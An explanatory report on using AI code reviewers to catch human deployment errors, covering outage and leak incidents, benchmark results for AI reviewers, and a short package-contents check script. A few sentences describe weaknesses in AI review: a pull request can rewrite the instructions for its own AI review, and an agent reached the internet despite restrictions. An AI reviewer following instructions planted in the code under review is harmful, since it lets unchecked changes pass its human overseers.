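# AI coding assistants as a check on human deployment errors, and how to build review around them

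## What is a deployment error, and where can an AI check for one?

Deployment is the process of turning finished code into software running for users, including building, packaging, configuring and releasing it. A deployment error is a human mistake in making, approving, packaging, configuring or releasing a change that harms the live system or exposes something private. The harm can be large. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites industry reports that rank configuration and deployment changes first among the triggers of cloud outages. It also cites a routine change to Meta's network configuration that made all of its services unreachable for six hours in October 2021, and an update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024.

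Many teams now ask an AI reviewer to look for such errors. An AI reviewer is a language model that examines a change and reports problems, and it can usually search the code and run tools. The best-known products check pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes that developers submit for review before merging them into the shared code, so they can miss the many deployment errors that happen at other points.

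### How code review got its present form

Reading a colleague's code to find errors became a formal procedure at IBM in 1976. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described a team of four people with fixed roles (moderator, designer, coder and tester) who followed five steps, from an overview to a follow-up that confirmed every repair. The inspection meeting was only for finding errors, which were fixed later. Sessions lasted two hours at most, because teams found fewer errors after that, and a full inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours. In one insurance company's program of 4,439 statements, inspection found 82% of all the errors eventually discovered. In Fagan's scheme, only the packaging and manuals were unfinished at the end of coding, so the code inspection came too early to cover them.

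Later forms of code review dropped the meeting. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces the change through research showing that people found most defects while reading alone, through open-source projects that reviewed code by email, and on to the pull request, which GitHub popularised after 2008. For a 2013 study of this lighter kind of review, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers and 165 managers at Microsoft, and finding defects was the top motive for 44% of each group. But when they sorted 570 review comments, only 78 (14%) concerned a defect, mostly a simple one such as an overlooked corner case, while 165 proposed tidier code. They rejected the explanation that the code just had few real defects, partly because the people they interviewed complained of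 reviewers who looked only for easy errors. Programmers told them that the hard part of reviewing was understanding the change and the reason for it. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, quotes a conclusion from later work at Microsoft that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep ones in the logic.

### One change on its way to users

An online shop might offer free delivery on orders of £40 or more, with the number 40 written into the code. A developer opens a pull request to move that number into a setting that managers can change. The pull request's diff is the set of lines it adds, removes or alters. In one of those lines, the developer has typed "more than" where the old code had "at least", so a customer whose order is exactly £40 now pays for delivery. An AI reviewer can see both versions and could well report the difference. Whether it is an error depends on what the shop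 wants, and the AI cannot look that up if nobody wrote it down. Teams can supply some of this information. For example, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, can read written guidance stored with the code and consult connected tools, such as a list of known issues.

Automated tests run next. These are fixed-rule checks, which always give the same result for the same input, and the typical mistake is a missing test. If the team tests only orders of £20 and £60, the tests pass without showing whether the code handles a £40 order correctly. An AI reviewer can point out the missing case. The error is harder for it to catch if the developer has also written the wrong rule into the test, because the test then matches the faulty code.

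A colleague now reviews the change, and may approve it without understanding it. An AI can read the same diff, but it has no record of how closely the colleague read it. Approval can also fail in more clerical ways. *Using Large Language Models to Support Automation of Failure Management* (2026) classified 76 failures in the pipeline that delivers SAP HANA, a commercial database. The most common cause, which accounted for 16 of them, was an error in the review process for changes that set which version of a container image (a ready-to-run bundle of software) the cloud service should use.

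The merge adds the approved change to the shared code. At this step, a developer can rely on an approval that is out of date. For example, a colleague may have renamed the settings file since the review, so two changes that were each correct when reviewed fail together. An AI reviewer could find the problem only if it runs again on the combined code. Copilot does not review a pull request again after new changes unless someone asks it to or configures it to.

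The next step is the build, which turns source code into a program that can run. If the developer forgot to add a file, the build may fail, and the developer will notice without an AI. Compilation errors accounted for 13 of the 76 SAP failures. An AI with the build log can save time by suggesting a cause, but the compiler has already stopped the fault. An outdated library is harder to catch if the build succeeds, because the AI can find it only if the log records the library's version.

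Packaging bundles a program with the files it needs. Omitting one line from the list of files to exclude can ship passwords or source code with the product, as in the leak of source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. An AI could report the stray file if it had a listing of the finished package, but that package doesn't exist yet when an AI reads only the diff. The AI may not read the whole diff either. Qodo, a competing vendor, says in *GitHub Copilot code review* that GitHub excludes some file types from Copilot's reviews, including logs and the files that manage a program's outside libraries.

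Configuration supplies the values that differ between running copies of the software, such as the £40 or the password to the shop's database. Engineers sometimes set these values by typing a command, which creates no pull request. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes an example at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Engineers were replacing the credentials that its file-storage service used to reach the underlying storage. They left out the part of the command that names the environment, so the new credentials went to a development copy. When they deleted the old ones, the production service lost access. For 67 minutes, all attempts to write data and about 35% of attempts to read it failed. An AI reviewing code would have had nothing to review, but one at the terminal could have compared the command with the written procedure. It could not easily have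 confirmed which credentials the live service was using, because even Cloudflare's engineers had no clear view of that.

A staged rollout releases a change to a small share of users or machines first and widens the release only if measurements stay normal. This limits the blast radius, the number of users or systems a faulty change can harm before someone stops it. People can still widen the release too early or leave a machine out. The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, documented the second kind of error in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight, a trading firm, installed new code on its eight order-routing servers over several days in July 2012, and a technician missed one. The staged rollout did not expose the mistake, presumably because the trading programme that the code was for did not open until 1 August. That morning, a reused switch in the software activated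 long-abandoned code on the eighth server, which turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million. An AI reading the diff might have objected to reusing the switch, but finding the missed server required a list of what each machine was running, which the diff did not contain.

Monitoring compares the live system with its normal state. At Meta, automated health checks compare machines that have a change with machines that don't, and most pipelines return to the previous version if a check fails. KL and colleagues stress that some faults appear only under real traffic and with real data, so no human or AI reading the change before the merge can observe them. The human error at this step is often a failure to get a warning to someone who will act on it. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails before the market opened, all naming the abandoned code,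 but Knight had not designed them as alerts and people generally did not read them. An AI could have noticed the emails, but stopping the orders would have required authority that Knight had not given to any automatic control on that system.

The last resort is rollback, returning the live system to its previous version, which people may wrongly assume is safe. Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, and the abandoned code then started up on those servers too. An AI might have predicted this if it knew what old code remained on the servers and what the reused switch would do to it. The latest diff alone would have given it little evidence.

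### Slips, lapses and mistakes

These errors differ in kind, and the kind affects what a checker needs to know. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason excludes involuntary actions and classifies errors by whether the action went as planned. If it did not, the error is a slip (a failure in carrying out the action) or a lapse (a failure of memory). If it did but the plan was inadequate, the error is a mistake, a narrower sense of the word than the everyday one. In Reason's medical examples, a doctor who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 makes a slip, a nurse who gives a dose late has a lapse, and a doctor who applies the wrong formula to a patient with kidney disease makes a mistake.

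Cloudflare's engineers meant to update production but typed a command that updated something else, which is a slip or close to one. The technician at Knight who missed the eighth server seems to have had a lapse, although the SEC did not establish why. Knight's rollback was a mistake in Reason's sense, because the engineers did what they had decided to do, but the decision was wrong.

A checker that knows the intention can look for slips and lapses by comparing it with the action. Often a plain list is enough, such as one that confirms there are eight servers and all eight have the new code. In a mistake, the action matches the plan, so the checker has to judge the plan itself. This takes knowledge of the system, and it is where a capable AI might add most over a list. Omissions are a problem for an AI reviewer working from a diff, because it has to notice what ought to be there but isn't.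 Reason calls omissions the most frequent type of error, and Fagan found that most of the logic errors in the insurance program were things missing from the code.

Reason also describes error traps, situations that lead different people to make the same error. Cloudflare's command was probably one, because it silently chose a default environment when the user didn't name one, and the engineers left the name out again while trying to repair the outage. Cloudflare's remedy was to move the task to a release tool that enforces the choice of environment.

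### Adviser, blocking check, approver

Wherever a team places an AI, it also has to decide what effect the AI's verdict will have. Usually the AI is an adviser, which can only comment. For example, findings from Anthropic's Code Review neither approve nor block a pull request, and by default Copilot's reviews do not count towards a team's required approvals.

A team can turn an AI reviewer that only gives advice into a check that blocks changes. Anthropic's review tool reports the number of findings at each severity level in a machine-readable form, so an engineer can set the pipeline to refuse a merge while serious findings remain. A person responsible for the code still has to approve the change.

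An AI approver can itself give the consent a change needs before it is merged. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced this role on 1 September, as a preview that is off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and new changes to the pull request cancel the approval. If a team requires one approval and nothing else, Copilot's can be enough, and the code can then be merged when no person other than its author has read it. Copilot also takes its review guidance from the proposed version of the code, so a pull request can change the instructions for its own review.

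Monperrus would make AI approval the normal case and keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a named person. Monperrus bases this argument on existing studies of what AI can do, not a new experiment, and concedes that a model may silently approve a change where an unsure human reviewer would typically speak up. That matters much more when the AI approves changes than when it only advises, because a human reviewer can still catch a fault that an adviser misses. A check that blocks releases can also delay a good one with a false alarm.

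### Recall and precision

Suppose ten changes are waiting and four contain one fault each. The AI reports a fault in five changes, three of the faulty ones and two good ones. Recall is the share of real faults that a check reports, here three of four, or 75%. Precision is the share of a check's reports that are real faults, here three of five, or 60%. Either number is easy to raise alone. An AI that reported a fault in all ten changes would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%. If it reported only the fault it was most confident about, and was right, it would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%.

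KL and colleagues faced the same trade-off with Meta's health checks. Engineers stopped investigating checks that fired too often, but a check too loose to fire caught nothing. Meta measured and tuned its checks for a year, cutting the false-positive rate across its systems from 12.1% to 2.7%.

Recall is the harder of the two to measure, because someone has to find out which faults the check missed. Fagan's 82% is a recall figure. Inspection found 38 errors per thousand statements, unit tests found 8 more, and six months of use revealed no others. Recall also depends on which faults are counted. Suppose the AI read only diffs, and the one fault it missed among the ten changes was a private file in the package. A benchmark built from diffs would leave that fault out, and the same AI would score three out of three. Most published measurements of AI reviewers concern bugs in source code, so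 they are a poor guide to how well those reviewers catch faults in packaging, configuration and release.

Detecting every fault doesn't prevent harm if the reports lead to no action. Knight received its first warning emails about an hour and a half before the market opened, but trading began anyway. Conversely, a health check sometimes rolls back a faulty change that every reviewer missed. A team that adds an AI to its pipeline therefore needs to check separately whether the AI finds the fault and whether the whole pipeline stops it.

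## How many bugs do AI reviewers catch, and which do they miss?

Published scores for AI reviewers range from about 10% to nearly 80%, partly because newer models do better than older ones and partly because studies use different standards for what a reviewer should find. One standard is bugs that people have since confirmed and fixed. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used such bugs to build a benchmark, CRBugBench. They wanted to know whether AI reviewers are good enough for a "lights-off" factory, where AI both writes and reviews the code with little or no human supervision. The benchmark has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private repositories at one large company.

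### Tracing each bug to the change that introduced it

Half of the open-source tasks use bugs that a human reviewer caught before the merge. The team gathered 1.4 million discussion threads from merged pull requests, dropped comments by bots or by the author of the change, and sampled 8,639 of the rest. A language model then removed threads about style, naming, tests and anything else that wasn't a bug. That left 865 threads, about one in ten, and 500 of those went into the benchmark.

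The bugs in the other 500 tasks escaped review. To find them, the team looked for later pull requests that fixed a reported bug and worked back to the pull request that had introduced it. They used SZZ, a method from 2005 that takes the lines a fix deleted or altered and looks up which earlier change last touched them. SZZ often identifies the wrong change, for example when someone tidied a line after the bug was introduced. The team therefore had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 check whether each identified change had introduced the bug, and it rejected 432 of 1,168.

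That check could not correct another weakness of SZZ, which cannot trace a bug whose fix only adds lines. Omissions, which Fagan found so common, are therefore probably rarer in this half of the benchmark than in real projects. Otherwise the collection seems sound. The researchers examined 40 of the bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real defects that a reviewer could have detected with the material available.

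The reviewers in these tests are agents, language models that work in a loop and can open files, search and run commands. Each agent gets the repository as it stood before the pull request, along with the diff, title and description, but isn't told that there is a bug. It lists its findings, most severe first. Three other models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) then decide by majority vote whether any finding matches the known bug. On 40 reviews that the researchers also marked, the AI judges agreed closely with them, with a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

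### Detection rates

The main score is recall, the share of known bugs that a reviewer reports, counting only its first five findings because developers have limited patience for long lists. Claude Opus 5, running in the command-line version of GitHub's Copilot, came first. Its first five findings included 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught before the merge and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards, or 71.9% overall. A review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 on average. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, scored 47.7% overall, so the best score rose by 24 points in about five months.

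| Model | Recall on bugs caught before merge | Recall on bugs found after merge | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 luna (a smaller model) | 63.9% | 47.8% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (a smaller model) | 43.0% | 23.0% | 2.9 |

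All ten models the team tested did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Bugs that are hard for people to catch seem to be hard for AI too, at least on average.

Part of Opus 5's lead comes from reporting more than twice as many findings as the older Opus models. If only the first finding counts, it catches 48.3% of the pre-merge bugs, barely more than Opus 4.6's 45.4%. But the number of findings doesn't explain the whole lead. When the team told Opus 4.8 to be more comprehensive, it produced nearly five findings per review, and its recall rose to 75.5% on pre-merge bugs and 52.6% on post-merge bugs. It was still well behind Opus 5 on the post-merge bugs, which people had missed. CRBugBench doesn't measure precision, so its results don't show how many of the extra findings were false alarms.

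A team can also raise recall by spending more. Raising GPT-5.6 luna's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its recall from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. The instruction to be comprehensive raised recall by up to 5.8 points for about 10% more money, and it beat most of the multi-agent setups the researchers tried. It did almost nothing for Opus 5, which was already thorough. A newer model can also miss bugs that the older one caught. Some switches between models caught more bugs overall but lost up to 8.9%, although switching to Opus 5 lost at most 1.2%.

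Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of later models on a narrower problem, security, in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* Their benchmark, SecPRBench, uses 265 vulnerabilities from nine widely used projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. They confirmed most of these by running an attack on the code before the change, after the change and after the repair. Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6, and GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 were statistically indistinguishable from Grok. The scoring counts a correct finding anywhere in the report, so it is a little more lenient than a top-five rule.

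SecPRBench also shows how quickly one company's models can improve. GPT-6 sol found 58 vulnerabilities that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol had found. Results also depend on the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. OpenAI's security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. A security harness from Anthropic raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the cost.

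### Private code is harder

In CRBugBench, four of the stronger models scored up to 25.5% lower on the 800 proprietary tasks than on the open-source ones. The private repositories average more than 100,000 source files, compared with about 3,000 for the open-source projects. In the open-source tasks, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the diff alone, compared with only 22.8% in the private ones. Finding the rest required knowing the project, reading other files or running the program.

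The team estimates that visibility accounts for only about a fifth of the gap, and suspects that more of it comes from specialised knowledge that models can't have learned in training. The open-source scores may also be too high, because models may have seen those projects, and even the later fixes, during training. SecPRBench offers a weak test of this. For five of the models, it included vulnerabilities fixed before their training data ended and others fixed afterwards. Four of the five did somewhat worse on the later ones, but none of the differences was statistically clear. Either way, a company with a large private codebase should expect its AI reviewer to find fewer than 72% of bugs.

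### The human score, and the bugs nobody found

CRBugBench gives human reviewers a recall of 50%, but that figure reflects how the benchmark was built and doesn't show that the best AI now reviews better than people do. The team chose 500 bugs that human reviewers had caught and 500 that they had missed. If it had chosen 800 and 200, the human score would have been 80%. The researchers report that their search found the two kinds in nearly equal numbers (49.7% and 50.3%), but that ratio depends on how many of each their filters let through, and they add that it could differ in projects with more or less thorough review.

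The 71.9% is a share of only the bugs that people commented on in review or fixed. The researchers had no way to collect faults that nobody noticed or that users put up with. Recall on all bugs would be lower if the undiscovered ones are mostly subtle, but it could be higher if AI is good at noticing things that people don't. An agent that reports a real but unknown bug gets no credit for it here.

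### What makes a bug hard to find

Yang, He and colleagues used a logistic regression to see which bugs the agents were less likely to find. It estimates how each feature of a task changes the odds of detection when the other features stay the same. An odds ratio below 1 means the feature makes detection less likely. The last column below converts each ratio into the probability of detecting a bug that an agent would otherwise find half the time.

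| Feature of the task | Odds ratio | Chance of detection, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Bug visible in the diff | 2.62 | 72% |
| Severe bug | 1.91 | 66% |
| Pull request that mixes kinds of change, such as code, tests and settings | 0.80 | 44% |
| Larger diff (by one standard deviation) | 0.59 | 37% |
| Pull request that is itself a bug fix, not a new feature | 0.52 | 34% |
| Usability bug, not a functional one | 0.45 | 31% |

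The programming language and the size of the repository had no significant effect. The result for bug fixes is perhaps the most surprising. The team guesses that an agent reviewing a fix focuses on whether it works and overlooks what else it may have broken. If so, AI review is weak on a kind of change where people also make mistakes, as Cloudflare's engineers did while repairing their outage.

SecPRBench's results agree only partly with CRBugBench's. Recall had little or no association with the size of a change, but it fell when the cause of the vulnerability was spread across more files. Agents found about seven in ten vulnerabilities when the cause lay in one file and fewer than four in ten when it lay in five or more, even among diffs of similar size. The two results may be compatible, because SecPRBench left out changes of more than 2,000 lines, and a large diff in CRBugBench may partly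 be a sign that the bug involves several files. Both analyses are observational, so neither can prove that splitting up a pull request would help an AI reviewer, although Yang, He and colleagues recommend it.

In the same regression, humans did much better than agents on maintainability problems, meaning code that works but will be awkward to change later (odds ratio 2.70). They did worse on severe bugs (0.45) and on reliability bugs such as crashes (0.59). The researchers suggest dividing the work accordingly, with people looking after the long-term health of the code.

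This comparison needs care because of how the bugs got into the benchmark. People rarely file bug reports about maintainability problems that slip through review, so these problems seldom enter the half of the benchmark that counts against humans. Severe bugs that slip through are much more likely to end up there. Humans would therefore look strong on maintainability and weak on severe bugs even if they were equally good at catching both. The result for agents doesn't have this problem, because the agents reviewed every task.

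### Where a review goes wrong

In CRBugBench, agents running six frontier models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2%, and diagnosed the bug in 56.2%. So out of every 100 runs, roughly 4 never opened the file, 15 opened it but reported nothing there, and 24 reported something other than the known bug. Opus 5 did better than average, commenting on the faulty file in 91.9% of its runs and diagnosing the bug in 75%, so about two-thirds of its misses were wrong diagnoses.

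The security study found the same pattern in different bugs and newer models. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different mechanism. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request with a reference to memory that curl would release when a connection closed. All eight agents reported a problem in the right file, but four said that curl never released the memory, and the GPT models called the line a logic error. A developer who believed the first explanation would look for a missing clean-up step instead of the leftover reference. A wrong diagnosis might still be useful if it makes someone look hard at the right lines, but neither study tested that.

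One likely reason for poor diagnoses is that agents mostly read code and seldom run it. In CRBugBench, reading and searching took up 75% of their turns and running code only 8%. Opus 5 ran code slightly more often than GPT-5.6 sol (9.7% of turns against 6.9%). Its runs were also longer, with half lasting beyond turn 35, while half of GPT-5.6 sol's were over by turn 17.

Running code sometimes helped Opus 5 catch bugs. On a change to yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, it fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code on them and reported that the code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages it tested. (The team had restricted internet access, evidently not completely, but their audit found no cheating.) On GitExtensions, a tool for managing code, Opus 5 installed the software needed for a build, checked the output and confirmed that a library file was missing. Packaging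 faults like this one were rare among the bugs, which were mostly in source code.

Agents also sometimes relied on a wrong description of the code. In a task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated what the programmer had intended rather than what the code did. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked the rest of the file against it. The few reported cases come from a close reading of 20 tasks, so they don't establish how often this happens.

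The Selenium case is still worrying for a team that wants AI to catch human slips. A reviewer can only recognise a slip by knowing what the author intended, and the pull request description is often the best record of that. An agent needs to use the description to learn what the author wanted without taking it as evidence that the code does it. Descriptions can also be wrong about the change. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found some agent-written pull requests whose descriptions listed changes that the code didn't contain. Only 1.7% of the pull requests it studied were badly inconsistent, but those took 3.5 times as long to merge.

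### Bugs or human comments?

The results so far measure AI reviewers against known bugs. Several studies instead compare the AI's comments with those of human reviewers, and the AI scores much lower. In the online shop, suppose the AI reports that a customer with an order of exactly £40 now pays for delivery, and the human reviewer's only comment is that the new setting needs a clearer name. The AI scores 100% when measured against known bugs but zero when measured against the human's comment.

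*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) had ChatGPT review 179 pull requests in which human reviewers had made 447 suggestions. ChatGPT made the same suggestion in 45 cases, or 10%. The figure rises to 23% if we include cases where it noticed the problem but was vague or proposed another solution. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is very old by now, so the 10% doesn't tell us how well current tools perform.

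Well over half of the human comments (266) proposed refactoring, which means tidying code without changing what it does. In one pull request, a constant had changed from a "time" to a "duration", and the reviewer wanted its name to change too. ChatGPT's review did not mention this. That counts as a miss under this standard, but CRBugBench's filters would have removed the comment before any AI was given the task.

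ChatGPT also made 1,189 comments that matched nothing the humans had written. The researchers could judge 269 of these and found 43% meaningful, 25% not meaningful and the rest too generic to be very useful. In one meaningful comment, ChatGPT identified a bug in Certbot, a program that manages security certificates for websites. Code that should have shortened a list of failed domains overwrote the list of renewed ones instead. The human reviewers had missed this bug, so it didn't count toward ChatGPT's 10%.

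ChatGPT did worse with more context. When it received every file in the pull request and the files that those imported, the share of matching comments fell from 10% to 4%, and the share of pull requests it approved without raising any issue rose from 4% to 56%. This seems to conflict with the evidence from CRBugBench that agents miss bugs because they lack context. Perhaps an old model handled very long inputs badly, and an agent that looks up what it needs would not have the same problem. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

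*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter version of the human standard. Its benchmark, c-CRAB, turns 234 human comments from 184 pull requests into automated tests, each of which fails on the original code and passes once the comment is addressed. A separate coding agent revises the code using the AI reviewer's review, and the reviewer's score is the share of tests that then pass. Claude Code scored 32.1%, Devin 24.8%, PR-Agent 23.1% and Codex 20.1%. Humans again score 100% by construction, because the tests come from their comments.

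This method can fail a reviewer that noticed the right problem. In one pull request, a new database field could hold only 200 characters. The human reviewer wanted a field type without that limit, while Claude Code spotted the limit but suggested raising or documenting it. Claude Code failed because the test checked the code for the human's preferred type. Zhang and colleagues defend this result by arguing that only the human's fix solved the underlying problem, which is fair in this case. But 82% of their tests check the code's text or structure instead of what it does when it runs. Two of the researchers also examined 50 tests and found that some were too closely tied to one way of making the fix.

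An AI reviewer can score low on c-CRAB and still write useful comments. Two of the researchers read 92 AI comments from six pull requests and judged 84% of them useful. The tools did best where the human reviewer had raised a problem of correctness or robustness, and worst on documentation and design. They passed between 7.9% and 27.0% of the maintainability tests. In one example, a human reviewer wanted the code to detect Google's Colab service the same way the rest of the project did, a convention that an outsider couldn't easily infer from the change. The c-CRAB results are better evidence than the CRBugBench regression that AI reviewers are weak on maintainability, because they don't depend on which problems people later reported as bugs.

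### How much the standard matters

Like c-CRAB, the pre-merge half of CRBugBench is drawn from human comments on open-source pull requests. The main difference is that CRBugBench keeps only the comments about bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from about the time of the c-CRAB study, found 59.1% of those bugs, while the best tool on c-CRAB passed 32.1% of its tests. Some of that gap must come from the fact that c-CRAB also requires a successful repair. Still, the gap suggests that AI reviewers are a good deal better at raising the bugs that human reviewers raise than the other issues humans raise.

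The standard used doesn't fully explain the differences in results. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also measured against known bugs, 174 of them from 11 Python projects, and its best systems found only about a third. Those systems used older models such as GPT-5.2 and could neither run code nor use tools. The closest comparison in CRBugBench is GPT-5.4, a slightly newer model with tools, which found 45.4% of the post-merge bugs within five findings. The two benchmarks draw their bugs from different projects, so the gap only roughly indicates how much tools and a newer model help.

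The same study has the clearest example of how the scoring method affects the results, because it scored the same reviews in different ways. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found 8.1% of the known bugs, but AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. A team that chose the product by whether its comments seemed sensible would have been pleased with it despite the many bugs it missed.

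Older research mostly measured how closely an AI's wording resembled a human's, which is a poor substitute for measuring which bugs it caught. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a human and Codex both warned that the same line would crash on malformed input, yet BLEU-4, a standard measure of shared phrases, scored their similarity as zero. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested such measures against human ratings and found that they undercounted valid comments about defects and that AI judges agreed with people substantially more often. But the three AI judges that Pereira and colleagues used agreed on which reviewers were better but not on how good they were, so scores from different judges aren't directly comparable.

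Researchers still disagree about which standard is right. Yang, He and colleagues object to using human comments as the standard because many are nitpicks that authors accept for social reasons, and because an AI gets no credit for a valid point that the human missed. Qodo's *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* argues that benchmarks traced back from bug fixes are too narrow because they neglect code quality and good practice. As a vendor, Qodo has an interest in a standard that rewards more kinds of comment, but it has a point, since a reviewer should also help keep code maintainable.

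Known bugs are the better standard for judging how well AI reviewers catch deployment errors, because the goal is to prevent harm to the live system, not to match another reviewer's taste. But these benchmarks leave out many of the mistakes people make in packaging and configuration. CRBugBench discarded review comments on files that weren't source code, Crupi and colleagues left out comments on configuration files, and SecPRBench excluded changes that only updated outside libraries or build information.

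## Which deployment mistakes should a fixed rule catch instead of an AI?

A fixed rule is a better check than an AI for mistakes whose results can be described exactly in advance, such as a package containing a file that must never be in it. In a well-known recent example, Anthropic published the source code of Claude Code along with the product on 31 March 2026.

### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic's programmers write Claude Code in about 1,900 files of TypeScript, a programming language. Before a release, a tool called a bundler combines such files into compact JavaScript, removing comments and shortening names. The result runs the same way but is very hard to read. When the program crashes, the error report gives a position in the bundled code, which means little to the programmers. To find the bug, they use a source map, a separate file that links each position in the bundled code to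 the matching line of the original. Customers don't need this file, which often contains the whole original code as well.

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Version 2.1.88 included a source map of about 60 megabytes, which security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed and announced on X. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, the map also pointed to a publicly downloadable archive of the original code in Anthropic's cloud storage.

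The leak exposed over 512,000 lines of code, including the instructions Claude Code gives its model, the permission rules for about 40 tools and several unreleased features. It did not expose customer data or credentials. Some commenters thought the harm was small, since the bundled code had always been public and a determined reader could already extract the instructions from it. Others pointed out that attackers can more easily get around a program's defenses against malicious instructions if they know where those defenses are.

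Anthropic could not undo the leak by withdrawing the package, because people had copied the code to GitHub within hours. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) reports that GitHub acted on Anthropic's takedown notice against a network of 8,100 repositories. The next day, Anthropic asked GitHub to restore all but one repository and 96 copies of it. A staged rollout would not have helped much, since a single download can leak a file. Mistakes that disclose something private therefore have to be caught before release, while later safeguards can still limit the harm from many other faults.

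NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* reports that an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source for the same reason in February 2025, and that Anthropic then withdrew that version and deleted the source map.

### What went wrong

Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. ITPro's *‘There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated’* takes its title from an explanation on X by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. Cherny added that the fault lay with "the process, the culture, or the infra" and not with an individual, but he did not say what the manual step was.

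Outside analysts mostly point to a missing exclusion rule. By default, npm packs nearly everything in a project's folder unless a file called .npmignore excludes it, and one line there, `*.map`, would have kept out every source map. In *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source*, the software company NodeSource argues that nobody added that line or looked at what was in the finished package. NodeSource also blames a known bug in Bun, the software that Anthropic used to bundle the code. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, whom AkitaOnRails quotes, denied this, saying that the bug affects a development server that Claude Code doesn't use. Bun may still have created the source map, since InfoQ reports that it creates source maps by default.

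Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, suggested that someone had taken a shortcut past the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic said nobody had bypassed them (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). If Anthropic is right, that arguably reflects worse on the safeguards, because the package passed through all of them with the source map inside.

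Cherny's account and the missing-rule explanation could both be true. If the releases just before 2.1.88 contained no map, the missing rule can't be the whole explanation, because it would have been missing then too. Something must also have created the map or left it in the folder for this release, and a badly performed manual step could have done that. Anthropic hasn't published enough detail to settle the matter. Whatever the cause, a team can prevent this kind of leak by checking the finished package.

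### A check in seven lines

The following Python script opens a finished package, lists the files in it and compares them with a list that the team has approved.

```python
import sys, tarfile

approved = set(open("approved-files.txt").read().splitlines())
packed = set(tarfile.open(sys.argv[1]).getnames())
extra = packed - approved
if extra:
    sys.exit("Not approved: " + ", ".join(sorted(extra)))
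```

Suppose the approved list contains `package/cli.js`, `package/package.json` and `package/README.md`. The command `npm pack` creates the package as a single archive without publishing it. If that archive also contains `package/cli.js.map`, the script prints the file's name and ends with an error, and the pipeline stops. Otherwise, the pipeline should publish that same archive, because a newly built one might be different.

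An approved list of files is safer than an exclusion rule. The rule `*.map` stops source maps but not a file of passwords or a stray archive, so the team has to anticipate each danger. An approved list blocks any file that isn't on it, including kinds nobody thought of. npm's `files` setting is an approved list, but programmers often list whole folders in it, and then any source map in those folders is published too.

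The script catches every error of this kind, as long as it runs and the list is right. No AI reviewer can guarantee that. The best one in CRBugBench found 71.9% of the known bugs, and although few of those concerned packaging, there is no reason to expect perfection there. A current model given a list of the package's files would very probably notice a 60-megabyte source map, but it makes little sense to rely on that when a few lines of code can check with certainty in under a second. An AI that read only the diff could at best notice that the exclusion rule was missing.

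The script has drawbacks. Every legitimate new file stops the release until someone approves it, and a person in a hurry may add a file to the list without asking why it is there. A person can also publish from a laptop without running the script. A team can prevent this by allowing only the pipeline to publish.

### What a list of file names misses

The script checks only file names, so it would pass a password typed into `cli.js`. It would also miss the same leak if the bundler wrote the source map into the end of the JavaScript file instead of into a separate file. Blocking the map would have kept outsiders from getting the address of the archive in Anthropic's cloud storage, but the archive would still have been open to anyone who found it.

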